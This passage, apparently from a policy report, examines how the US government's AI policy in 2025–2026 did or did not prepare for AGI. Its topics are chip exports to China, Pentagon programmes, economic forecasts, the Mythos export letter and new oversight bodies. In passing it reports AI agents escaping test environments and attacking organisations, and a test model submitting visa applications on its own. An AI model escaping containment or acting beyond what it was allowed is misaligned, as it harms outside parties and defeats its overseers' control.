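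The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. According to a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, the Commerce Department showed the company its proposed conditions for the sales, and Nvidia then collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance and passed on their position to officials. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* notes that it isn't clear whether the department accepted any of the changes. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but it is strange to consult the buyers on their own restrictions if they might be rivals in a race to AGI.

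Even so, the administration never granted Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips in China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. By then the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. That gap gave American companies an advantage in cost and electricity, though Chinese companies could partly make up for it by using more of the older chips.

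The market-share theory most likely gave officials a respectable reason to do what Huang and the trade negotiators already wanted. Some officials may still have expected AGI soon. But the decision-makers don't seem to have treated that possibility as a reason to block the exports, even though the calculation above suggests that a fairly small probability could have justified doing so. Their decisions are better evidence of the administration's priorities than of any official's private forecast.

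Members of Congress were more willing to give up the sales. In July 2026 they moved to put three measures on chip exports to China into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The bills under discussion by December would let Congress block licences, require location tracking in advanced chips and press allies to stop servicing Chinese chipmaking machines. At Huang's hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of boosting profits by "putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), a complaint that doesn't depend on anyone ever building AGI. She also asked why the government had let him.

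### Is racing a mistake?

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States shouldn't race to AGI even if AGI is close, for three reasons: the United States might lose, since at most one country can win; the race could start a war; and the winner might lose control of the AGI it built.

Their argument about war doesn't depend on AI being as powerful as governments fear. A rival's AI is harder to measure than its missiles, so both sides might go into a crisis thinking they would win. A government that expected its rival's AI to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel pressure to use them first, even if the fear was unfounded. Countries that felt they were falling behind might also hand more launch decisions to machines to save time.

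The argument about control is the most damaging to the case for racing because it applies to the winner too. A country that is only a few months ahead has to choose between spending those months on safety and keeping its lead. If it chooses the lead, it could be the first to build a machine that nobody can control. Supporters of racing can reply that a less careful rival would be worse, but that supports building a large lead and then slowing down, rather than removing safety rules at the start.

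In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticizes a related belief, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any safety rule could. He argues that this belief assumes that a lead will last, that regulation greatly slows companies down, and that moving faster makes a country safer overall.

He counters the first by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If leads disappear that quickly, a country that drops its safety rules gets only a brief advantage, while the danger remains. This is also a problem for the race for customers, because buyers can switch when a Chinese model is nearly as good and cheaper. But small gaps on standard tests can hide larger ones on difficult tasks, and in a fast enough take-off, a lead of a few months might be enough.

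His evidence on the second assumption is weaker. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage innovation. His example is environmental standards, which he credits with helping to create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. But those standards gave buyers and companies a reason to want electric cars, and tests for dangerous capabilities don't create a new market like that, though they might make customers trust AI more.

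The usual reply to all these critics is that China won't slow down. Abiri quotes OpenAI's March 2025 warning to the White House about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The same worry made Vance reluctant to pause, and Trump has often made similar arguments against regulation. China's efforts to build its own chip industry show that the worry has some basis.

But a country can want to lead in AI without racing to superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues don't think China is set on that race yet. If they are right, an American sprint could push China into racing. They want the United States to improve safety both alone and with other countries, though as of November 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed on little more than further talks about AI guardrails. Their advice is also risky, because China could change course quickly once it saw that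 AGI was possible, and American officials might not find out for months.

Whether or not the claim that China won't slow down is a good argument against a pause, it is a bad argument for selling China chips, because a determined rival would use them to go faster. Officials who resisted regulation for fear of China and also approved H200 exports to China could be consistent only if they thought the chips would help American sales more than Chinese AI. The sooner they expected AGI, the harder that would have been to believe.

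## Did federal programmes, budgets and economic projections prepare for AGI?

Federal programmes, budgets and economic projections mostly did not prepare for AGI. In 2025 and 2026, the Trump administration spent money and staff time on AI largely to speed up science and equip the armed forces. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for AGI but gave the committee no budget or staff of its own. The Congressional Budget Office, Congress's economic forecaster, expected the economy over the next decade to look much like it had over the last.

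### The Genesis Mission

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. On 24 November 2025, Trump signed a similar-sounding order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". McKenzie (2025) reported that members of his administration also compared it to the Apollo programme.

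Genesis has a different goal, though. Trump told the Energy Department to build an "American Science and Security Platform", which would connect the supercomputers at its national laboratories with commercial cloud computing and the government's scientific data. Researchers would use the platform to train models for particular fields of science and to build AI agents that suggest and test hypotheses. Some tests would run in robotic laboratories, where software could choose an experiment, have a robot run it, and use the result to choose the next one.

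Counting from the day Trump signed the order, the Energy Department had these deadlines.

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges for the platform |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing that government and industry could supply |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more data |
| 22 July 2026 | Review the robotic laboratories that could take part |
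| 21 August 2026 | Try to show the platform working on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 | Send the president the first annual report |

Trump didn't mention AGI in the order. The challenges had to cover priority fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy, critical materials and semiconductors. The Department of Energy (2025) gave the aim as doubling "the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", which would take growth of about 7% a year.

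That is a very ambitious goal for science, but a modest one for anybody who expected AGI by 2028, because laboratories would then have had about seven years to use as many artificial researchers as they could afford to run. Such a person would expect only a doubling by 2035 if they thought physical experiments would greatly slow research. The Action Plan makes a version of that argument, so the goal doesn't rule out a belief in near-term AGI, but it fits better with steady improvement in the kind of AI that already existed.

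Genesis could still bring AGI closer, even though AGI is not its goal. Trump wanted a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", and any better chips or automated research methods the programme produced would help AI companies as well as physicists.

The funding was far below the scale of the Manhattan Project. Trump named no sum in the order and made its tasks subject to available appropriations in six places. Congress had already set aside $150 million for scientific AI models at the Energy Department in the July 2025 tax and spending law, and the department announced more than $300 million of investments that December. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, nearly 1% of US GDP in 1945. The same share of GDP today would be roughly $260 billion.

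### Stargate and private money

Private investors were spending on that scale. On 21 January 2025, the day after revoking Biden's order, Trump hosted the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank at the White House. They announced Stargate, a company that intended to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, were the other initial investors.

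The government put no money into Stargate. Trump offered to use emergency powers to help the project get enough electricity, and he praised it for creating jobs and keeping the technology in the United States. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, told the same audience that AGI was coming very soon. Trump could welcome the investment without agreeing with Son, because SoftBank's shareholders and lenders would bear the loss if Son was wrong.

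Even investors could back data centres without believing in AGI. The chips lose most of their value within about five years, so buyers must earn the money back quickly. AGI would let them do that, but so would enough customers paying for chatbots, coding tools and image generators. Investors can also build too much without expecting AGI, as British investors did with railways in the 1840s and American telephone companies did with fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. A government that helps to build data centres could therefore be preparing for AGI or encouraging an ordinary industrial boom, and it is impossible to tell which from the buildings alone.

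Pentagon officials saw private spending as a reason for the government to spend less. In May 2026 the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee that companies had put more than $400 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) cites expert estimates that the Chinese state has invested $150 billion to $300 billion in energy and computing for AI in recent decades, compared with tens of billions in coordinated American federal investment. He concluded that his office should harness private money and not try to outspend it. That makes sense for a military that wants good software, but it is harder to reconcile with the commission's idea of a government racing to acquire AGI, unless officials assumed they could buy AGI from whichever company built it.

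### The Pentagon's strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy as a six-page memorandum. (Trump had renamed the Defense Department the Department of War the previous September, at least for everyday use.) The unclassified text never mentions AGI, though its classified annex might (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force quickly. He started seven projects, including swarms of AI-enabled weapons, agents to help plan battles, and chatbots for the department's three million staff. Each had six months to produce a first demonstration. Companies would have to supply their newest models in a form the department could deploy within 30 days of public release. A new board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by law.

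Despite his urgency, Hegseth's time frame was long. He wrote that AI would redefine military affairs "over the next decade" and that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future". He described a contest in which armies keep replacing their software and the one that replaces it fastest stays ahead, whereas a race to AGI would have a finish, or at least a moment when one side gained a decisive lead.

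Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a bigger danger for the department than "the risks of imperfect alignment", a sentence that has attracted particular attention and can be read in two ways. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue the goals its makers intend. If Hegseth meant that, he was willing to deploy systems that might not do so. That risk would be tolerable in a tool that drafts reports but alarming in an AGI that controls weapons, so the sentence would be good evidence that he wasn't thinking about AGI. But officials also use "alignment" to mean agreement between offices, and the sentence comes in a passage about speed in a large bureaucracy, so he may only have meant that the department shouldn't wait for everyone to agree.

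Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) wrote in *The NDAA* that the memorandum "seemingly prized speed above all else". They contrasted it with the 2026 defence law's section on security standards for AI contractors, which tells the Pentagon to weigh the benefit of reducing security risks against the harm of slowing AI down. Another section gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish a standard method for assessing its models, about 17 months after Hegseth asked for new models within 30 days. Congress also made assessments compulsory only for operational systems with at least 500 users a year. An early AGI could easily be exempt, because, as Basumallik and colleagues pointed out, some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few people.

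By May 2026 the department's achievements were mostly in ordinary uses of AI. Michael (2026), in *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, reported that 1.4 million people had used the department's chatbot service, GenAI.mil, in its first five months. Michael, who runs research and engineering, called this arguably the fastest adoption of advanced AI in the history of the federal government. Users had entered 65 million prompts, or about nine per user per month. His best example was an army corps that had used the service to write a 2,000-page order for an exercise. Nine writers finished it in six weeks, whereas such orders had usually taken six to nine months.

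Stanley said the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help find targets, had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the war with Iran that began in February 2026. These effects are large, but they came from models that already existed.

The closest thing to an AGI programme in Stanley's testimony was his plan for national computing centres of at least 100 megawatts each, where the department could train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. They would form the top tier of a network that also included regional centres and portable ones small enough to fit in a truck or a backpack.

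By a rough calculation, a 100-megawatt centre could run around 70,000 H100 or H200 chips, assuming each uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. At 40% of their maximum speed, the chips would take about six weeks to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The Pentagon could therefore train a model that would have been enormous in 2023. But some of Stargate's sites were designed to use ten times as much power, so centres of this size wouldn't let the Pentagon catch up with the leading companies.

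Stanley also gave a simpler reason for wanting government computing, which was that Iran had attacked commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones and missiles early in the war. An army that relies on AI to choose targets has good reason to want computers that an enemy can't easily destroy.

### The committee on AGI

The clearest federal commitment to think about AGI came from Congress. In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. A version of it became section 1535 of the defence law for 2026. The body was by then called the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, but its list of duties still included AGI.

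The defense secretary had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part of the report must be public. Its members include the deputy secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking officers of the armed services, according to AGORA's copy of the law. The committee must write a policy for adopting and controlling systems more advanced than any that exist. It must also study which technologies could lead to AGI, whether adversaries are pursuing it, how to defend against an adversary that uses it, and how commanders could override an AI's decisions.

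If the members did all this well, it would be serious preparation. But Basumallik and colleagues found no public evidence by 30 June 2026 that the committee existed or had met. They didn't think this was necessarily a bad sign, since the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either. They were more worried that busy senior officers would hand the work to subordinates, who would write a report that satisfied Congress and leave the hard questions for later. Depending on when the committee started, it might meet only three or four times before the report was due.

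Stanley and Michael both belong to the committee because of their jobs, and both testified about the department's technology six weeks after the April deadline. Stanley didn't mention AGI or the committee in his written statement, and Michael didn't mention either in his section on AI. They may have had nothing to announce so soon, but a science and technology hearing would have been a natural place to mention a new body they took seriously.

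Some members of Congress did take it seriously. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. In his letter, reprinted in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he asked whether AI systems could become so good at AI research that capabilities would rise very quickly, and whether that could give one country "an enduring AI lead". He also asked how the United States would notice if China was close to that point or was building advanced AI in secret data centres.

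Those are the right questions for anyone planning around a take-off. Banks didn't claim to know the answers. He made a good case for planning without a forecast, writing that nobody knows whether progress will be fast or slow and that the department should prepare for both.

In June 2026 a House member proposed a draft amendment that would make Stanley's office run an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to study what AGI would mean for national security (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The proposal for a second body suggests that at least one legislator didn't think the first was enough.

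The Pentagon's AGI committee will expire on 31 December 2027, about a year before Trump's term ends. Many such bodies have an end date, and Congress could renew this one. But anybody who thought 2028 was a likely year for AGI would have been unwise to schedule the committee to close just before that year.

### What economists assumed

AGI would probably show up in an economic forecast as faster growth in productivity, meaning output per hour or per worker. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected very little such acceleration. In its outlooks of January 2025 and February 2026, it projected that the economy would grow by an average of about 1.8% a year after inflation over the following decade, and that unemployment would stay below 5%. The later outlook included a small boost to productivity from AI.

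If 1.4 of the 1.8 percentage points of growth come from higher productivity and the other 0.4 from a larger workforce, then AI that doubled productivity growth would raise economic growth to 3.2% a year. The table starts from an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's in 2025, and includes a much faster growth rate for comparison.

| Annual growth | Total growth after ten years | Size of the economy |
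|---|---|---|
| 1.8% (CBO's average) | 20% | $35.9 trillion |
| 3.2% (doubled productivity growth) | 37% | $41.1 trillion |
| 10% (China in its fastest decades) | 159% | $77.8 trillion |

Doubling productivity growth would make the economy about 15% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been, a gain worth more than $5 trillion a year. Such a doubling wouldn't require AGI. American productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, when companies were adopting computers and the internet, and stayed high for almost a decade. CBO's forecasters weren't predicting a repeat of that, let alone machines that could do most people's jobs.

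CBO's forecasters may still have thought AGI was possible. CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, and a forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance can have nearly the same middle forecast as one who gives it none. CBO also works for Congress, so its forecasts are not evidence of what Trump's advisers expected.

The administration was more optimistic about growth. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made 3% annual growth one of his main goals before he took office. By the same arithmetic, reaching it would take nearly double the productivity growth that CBO expected, unless the workforce grew much faster. But Bessent mostly justified the goal with tax cuts, deregulation and cheaper energy, and politicians had promised 3% growth long before ChatGPT.

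The White House Council of Economic Advisers came closer to taking AGI's possible effects seriously. In January 2026 it published a paper comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution, which made the countries that industrialised first much richer than the rest. Like Vance's comparison in Paris, this one is about how large the change could be and doesn't depend on the change coming before 2029.

### Jobs and taxes

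Plans for unemployment and lost tax revenue would be much better evidence than data centres of whether the government expected AGI soon. Few governments would draw up a plan for AI replacing most office workers unless they thought it might happen fairly soon. Unemployment insurance usually pays for up to 26 weeks, which helps someone between jobs but would do little for an accountant whose whole profession had gone.

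The federal government also depends heavily on taxing work. A single person who earns $80,000 a year generates about $21,000 in income and payroll taxes, including the employer's share. If the employer replaced that worker with an AI system that costs $20,000 a year and kept the savings as profit, the government would collect about $14,000 on the extra profit at the 21% corporate rate. It would lose about $7,000 a year. If the same thing happened to five million workers, it would lose $35 billion a year, not counting any benefits it paid them.

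The real loss could be smaller, because some of those workers would find other jobs, the AI company would pay tax on its own profits, and cheaper services could help the rest of the economy grow. Dean Ball had speculated that growth from AI might even pay off the federal debt. A Treasury that took AGI seriously would want estimates of both possibilities, because a large loss of revenue would require new taxes, while strong growth might allow lower ones.

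There is little sign that the administration planned how to pay benefits or raise revenue if wages collapsed. The Action Plan proposed a research hub at the Labor Department, and the Congressional Budget Office had published a general report in December 2024 on how AI might affect jobs and the federal budget, but neither amounts to such a plan. When Trump's new AI task force first met, in October 2026, it agreed to address cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Jobs weren't on that list, although the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on those risks "and other concerns".

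Officials could have been planning in private, since news that the White House was preparing for mass unemployment might have caused a panic. But a secret plan would be of limited use, because large changes to taxes or benefits have to go through Congress, which usually takes months of public argument. Officials can more easily keep a plan for guarding an AI laboratory classified until they need it.

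The lack of a visible plan should therefore count for more than Vance's silence about AGI in Paris, but not for much. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an administration expecting AGI by 2028 would have a 40% chance of publishing some plan for jobs or taxes by late 2026, and one that didn't expect it would have a 5% chance. Someone who initially saw a 25% chance that the administration expected AGI by then should lower that to about 17% after seeing no plan. The 40% is the most debatable figure, because governments often fail to prepare for things they expect. American officials have known for decades that Social Security's trust fund would run short in the 2030s, and Congress still hasn't agreed on a fix.

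## What did the government do when more capable models arrived in 2026?

In 2026 federal officials asked to examine powerful models before their release, cut off foreigners' access to two of them, and told AI companies to report incidents promptly. They were mostly reacting to what AI could already do, especially hacking, and most of the new measures were voluntary. The main exception was a June letter that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide.

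### The March framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its proposals for a national AI law. It wanted Congress to override state laws that burden AI developers, and to leave regulation to existing agencies instead of creating a new one. The proposals also covered children's safety, electricity bills near data centres, copyright, free speech and training for workers.

People already blamed these problems on AI. On frontier models, officials mainly wanted national security agencies to have enough technical expertise to understand them and plan for any dangers. Someone who expected AGI by 2028 would want that too, but would probably have made it the main part of the law. So as late as March, the administration was asking Congress for much the same things it had wanted in the 2025 Action Plan.

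### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, which helps both people who want to repair the software and people who want to break into it. The models' abilities alarmed senior officials, and in May Google, xAI and Microsoft agreed to submit models for security testing, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. The details of the new agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, according to the financial news site Traders Union.

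According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI, which runs these tests, still concentrated on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, the three dangers Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had named a year earlier. It was testing more companies' models in 2026, but there is little sign that it was looking for a wider range of dangers.

Trump was ready to sign an order on advanced models in late May and had invited AI executives to the White House, but he called off the signing. CIO Dive attributes this to industry objections. He signed a new version on 2 June. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical. But one change mattered a great deal to the companies, as the first draft asked for access to new models 90 days before release and the final order asked for up to 30, according to Tom's Hardware.

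The order has four main parts:

- Developers may give the government early access to their most capable models, and may work with it to choose "trusted partners" who also get early access.
- The National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency and NIST will build a classified benchmark to decide which models are capable enough to count.
- Agencies must strengthen federal cyber defences within 30 days and set up a clearinghouse for information about AI and cybersecurity.
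- The attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Officials had until 1 August to design the arrangement for early access, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

The companies had good reason to resist a 90-day wait. A different company had been taking the lead on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities about every seven weeks, so a company that held back its best model for 90 days might lose the lead before it could sell the model. Even 30 days is more than half the time a company typically held the lead. If every company waited equally long, none would fall behind the others, but a voluntary scheme can't guarantee that. A company can lose less time by giving the government access while the company finishes its own tests.

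Lawyers disagreed about how much the order changed. Ropes & Gray (2026) called it the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before release. That overlooks CAISI's work, although the order gave such testing the president's explicit backing. Austin and Barsky (2026), in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, saw a "notable shift" from a nearly hands-off approach. Alston & Bird (2026) emphasised continuity, because Trump expressly ruled out using the order to create any licence or permit for AI models.

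Trump's own explanation supports Alston & Bird's view. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and presents cybersecurity as a way to strengthen America's "global AI dominance".

The classified benchmark shows most clearly which dangers officials had in mind. Biden's 2023 order identified the models it covered mainly by the computing power used to train them, which is a rough guide to general ability. Trump's order is about cybersecurity, so its benchmark presumably measures hacking skill, though outsiders can't check because it is classified. Such a benchmark is a better way to find models that can hack, but it might miss a model that is excellent at AI research and mediocre at hacking, even though that model could do more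 to start a take-off.

### Cutting off foreign users

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration imposed a much stricter restriction on Anthropic. On 12 June Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models in the United States or abroad. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the government's order to Anthropic unprecedented.

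Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards against misuse, and offered Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a smaller group. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and then have the model find previously unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said the government hadn't given it detailed written evidence.

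Lutnick used a tool called an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, can write privately to a company and tell it that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement applies immediately, with no public consultation. In the letter to Anthropic, he cited two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
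- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits the letter poorly, because it concerns a short list of countries and the letter covered nearly every foreigner. Even a Canadian programmer needed a licence, though the concern was that Russian spies might want the same model.

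A more basic problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable sees only its answers, not its weights or code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet wasn't an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the BIS website. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have it.

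The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a foreign laboratory could gradually copy the technology by training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is unconvincing. The regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing the program an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

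The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested another argument, that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to make a controlled item. The user clearly receives those answers, so this argument would avoid the question of whether access is enough. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than particular answers, so it doesn't seem to rely on this argument.

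Lawfare had called the legal framework "facially plausible" before anyone outside the government and Anthropic had seen the letter. The government's legal case looked weaker once Bloomberg published the letter. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to overturn the order, arguing in part that Lutnick had exceeded his powers.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He also exempted foreign staff at those partners and at Anthropic. He didn't mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That order makes sense if officials trusted the vetting of users more than the safeguards inside the model.

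On the same day, another AI developer said it was releasing its newest models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and had given officials their names. It called this a short-term step while it helped officials develop "a repeatable process". The request was voluntary, but the company's competitor had just lost two products overnight. Threats can make voluntary schemes work, but this one would be less credible if Legion LegalTech won its case.

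The June letter is one of the few times the administration gave up something valuable because a model was too capable. It withdrew an American product from customers around the world, even though Lutnick usually wanted to protect market share. But his reason was that people could already use the model for hacking, so a government that thought AGI was 40 years away might have done the same. The administration had also clashed with Anthropic earlier in the year, when it tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", so officials may have acted against it more quickly than they would have against a company they liked.

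### Trump's reply to calls for a slowdown

Over the summer, AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked outside organisations, most notably the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Companies often disclosed these incidents weeks or months later. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed.

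Trump rejected the idea the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", who he said were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also said that winning the race with China would help deal with the risks.

Around the same time, he phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told him over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". He also said on the call that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

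These remarks are closer to a forecast than most of what Trump has said about AI. He denied that AI would take over, though not that AGI would arrive. Somebody could expect AGI in 2028 and still be confident that people would control it. But calling the warnings a hoax doesn't address the evidence that prompted them, which was that models had already attacked a company without anybody asking them to.

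His claim that winning would reduce the risks is harder to dismiss, because a country with a secure lead could test its models more carefully without losing it. But that would require slowing down at some point, which he had just refused to do.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as Forbes reported in *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). Microsoft, which had agreed to government tests in May, wasn't among the six.

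These are much the same safeguards that American companies use against accounting fraud. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress passed a law that requires publicly traded companies to maintain financial controls, hire independent auditors and have a board committee oversee them. This approach has worked fairly well, and it suits a government that wants companies to do most of the checking.

But the accord lacks two things that make financial audits useful. Accountants work to detailed standards, so they can say whether a company has met them, whereas there is no agreed way to tell whether a frontier model is under adequate control. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can also go to prison, but Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means a company can break it without breaking the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive their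 customers, so a company that advertised an audit it never had might get into trouble, but one that simply left the accord probably wouldn't.

The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) described the companies as effectively policing themselves. The accord still included more than Trump had sought in 2025, when he gave up compulsory reporting and asked for nothing in return. It was also a reaction to present dangers. An outside auditor could have investigated why models were escaping their tests in the summer of 2026.

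### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. Clayton knows how that kind of auditing works because he used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the rules on company accounts. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. The group also includes Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter, and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

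Trump tasked the Force with making sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He said many people thought the technology was bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also wanted the Force to consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

The Force held its first meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *The Task Force Is Real* (White Rabbit Report, 2026), a newsletter that draws on a copy of the charter obtained by Politico, lists the topics as risks, civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for models and overregulation, and says the Force can extend the deadline. As of December, the Force doesn't appear to have published a report.

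Government leaders warned AI companies that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael began building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton and the national cyber director took charge of a working group on the accord.

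The warning was stern, but the first meeting didn't cover any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it. Officials could send another letter like the one in June. The FTC can investigate companies, and federal agencies could stop buying a company's products. These are indirect ways to punish a company for not reporting an incident, and none sets in advance what it must report or how soon.

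On 12 November the task force discussed cyberattacks on banks, power companies and emergency services. Michael described progress on national standards for AI companies to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also looked for ways to encourage operators of critical services to disclose attacks without fear of being sued. This depended partly on Congress, because a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December. If it lapsed, a bank's lawyers might advise the bank not to disclose an attack.

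Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes another part of Clayton's remit, to develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". The phrase better describes harm done by people using AI than harm a model causes on its own. But the Force also asked Trump's science advisers to study "model control and accountability". Lutnick had left autonomous behaviour off CAISI's list of dangers in 2025, so this request was a real change. Escaping agents and a model that applies for visas had by then met Lutnick's own test that a danger be demonstrable.

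### The Justice Department task force

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its six functions. The task force organises the department's civil and criminal cases involving AI, keeps investigations from interfering with each other, recommends priorities and acts as the department's contact with Clayton's group. It also gives guidance on prosecutions and compliance, and it took over an earlier task force from January.

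The sixth function is surprising because the department created the January group to challenge state AI laws that it thought were inconsistent with "global AI dominance". The new task force must therefore both protect the public from the misuse of AI and sue states, some of which may have passed their laws to protect the public too. Those aims can conflict. If a state required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, for instance, one part of the task force might find the reports useful while another tried to get the law struck down.

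The memorandum deals mainly with foreign governments, international criminal gangs and fraudsters. Attorney General Todd Blanche said he wanted to ensure that important technologies "are not manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors need a person or company to charge, so their focus on misuse is natural. They could charge a developer whose model broke into a computer on its own, but would usually have to prove that someone at the developer intended the break-in or was at least reckless.

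All this work concerns crimes people can already commit with AI. On the day of the announcement, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment accusing someone of using generative AI in a large fraud.

### Talks with China

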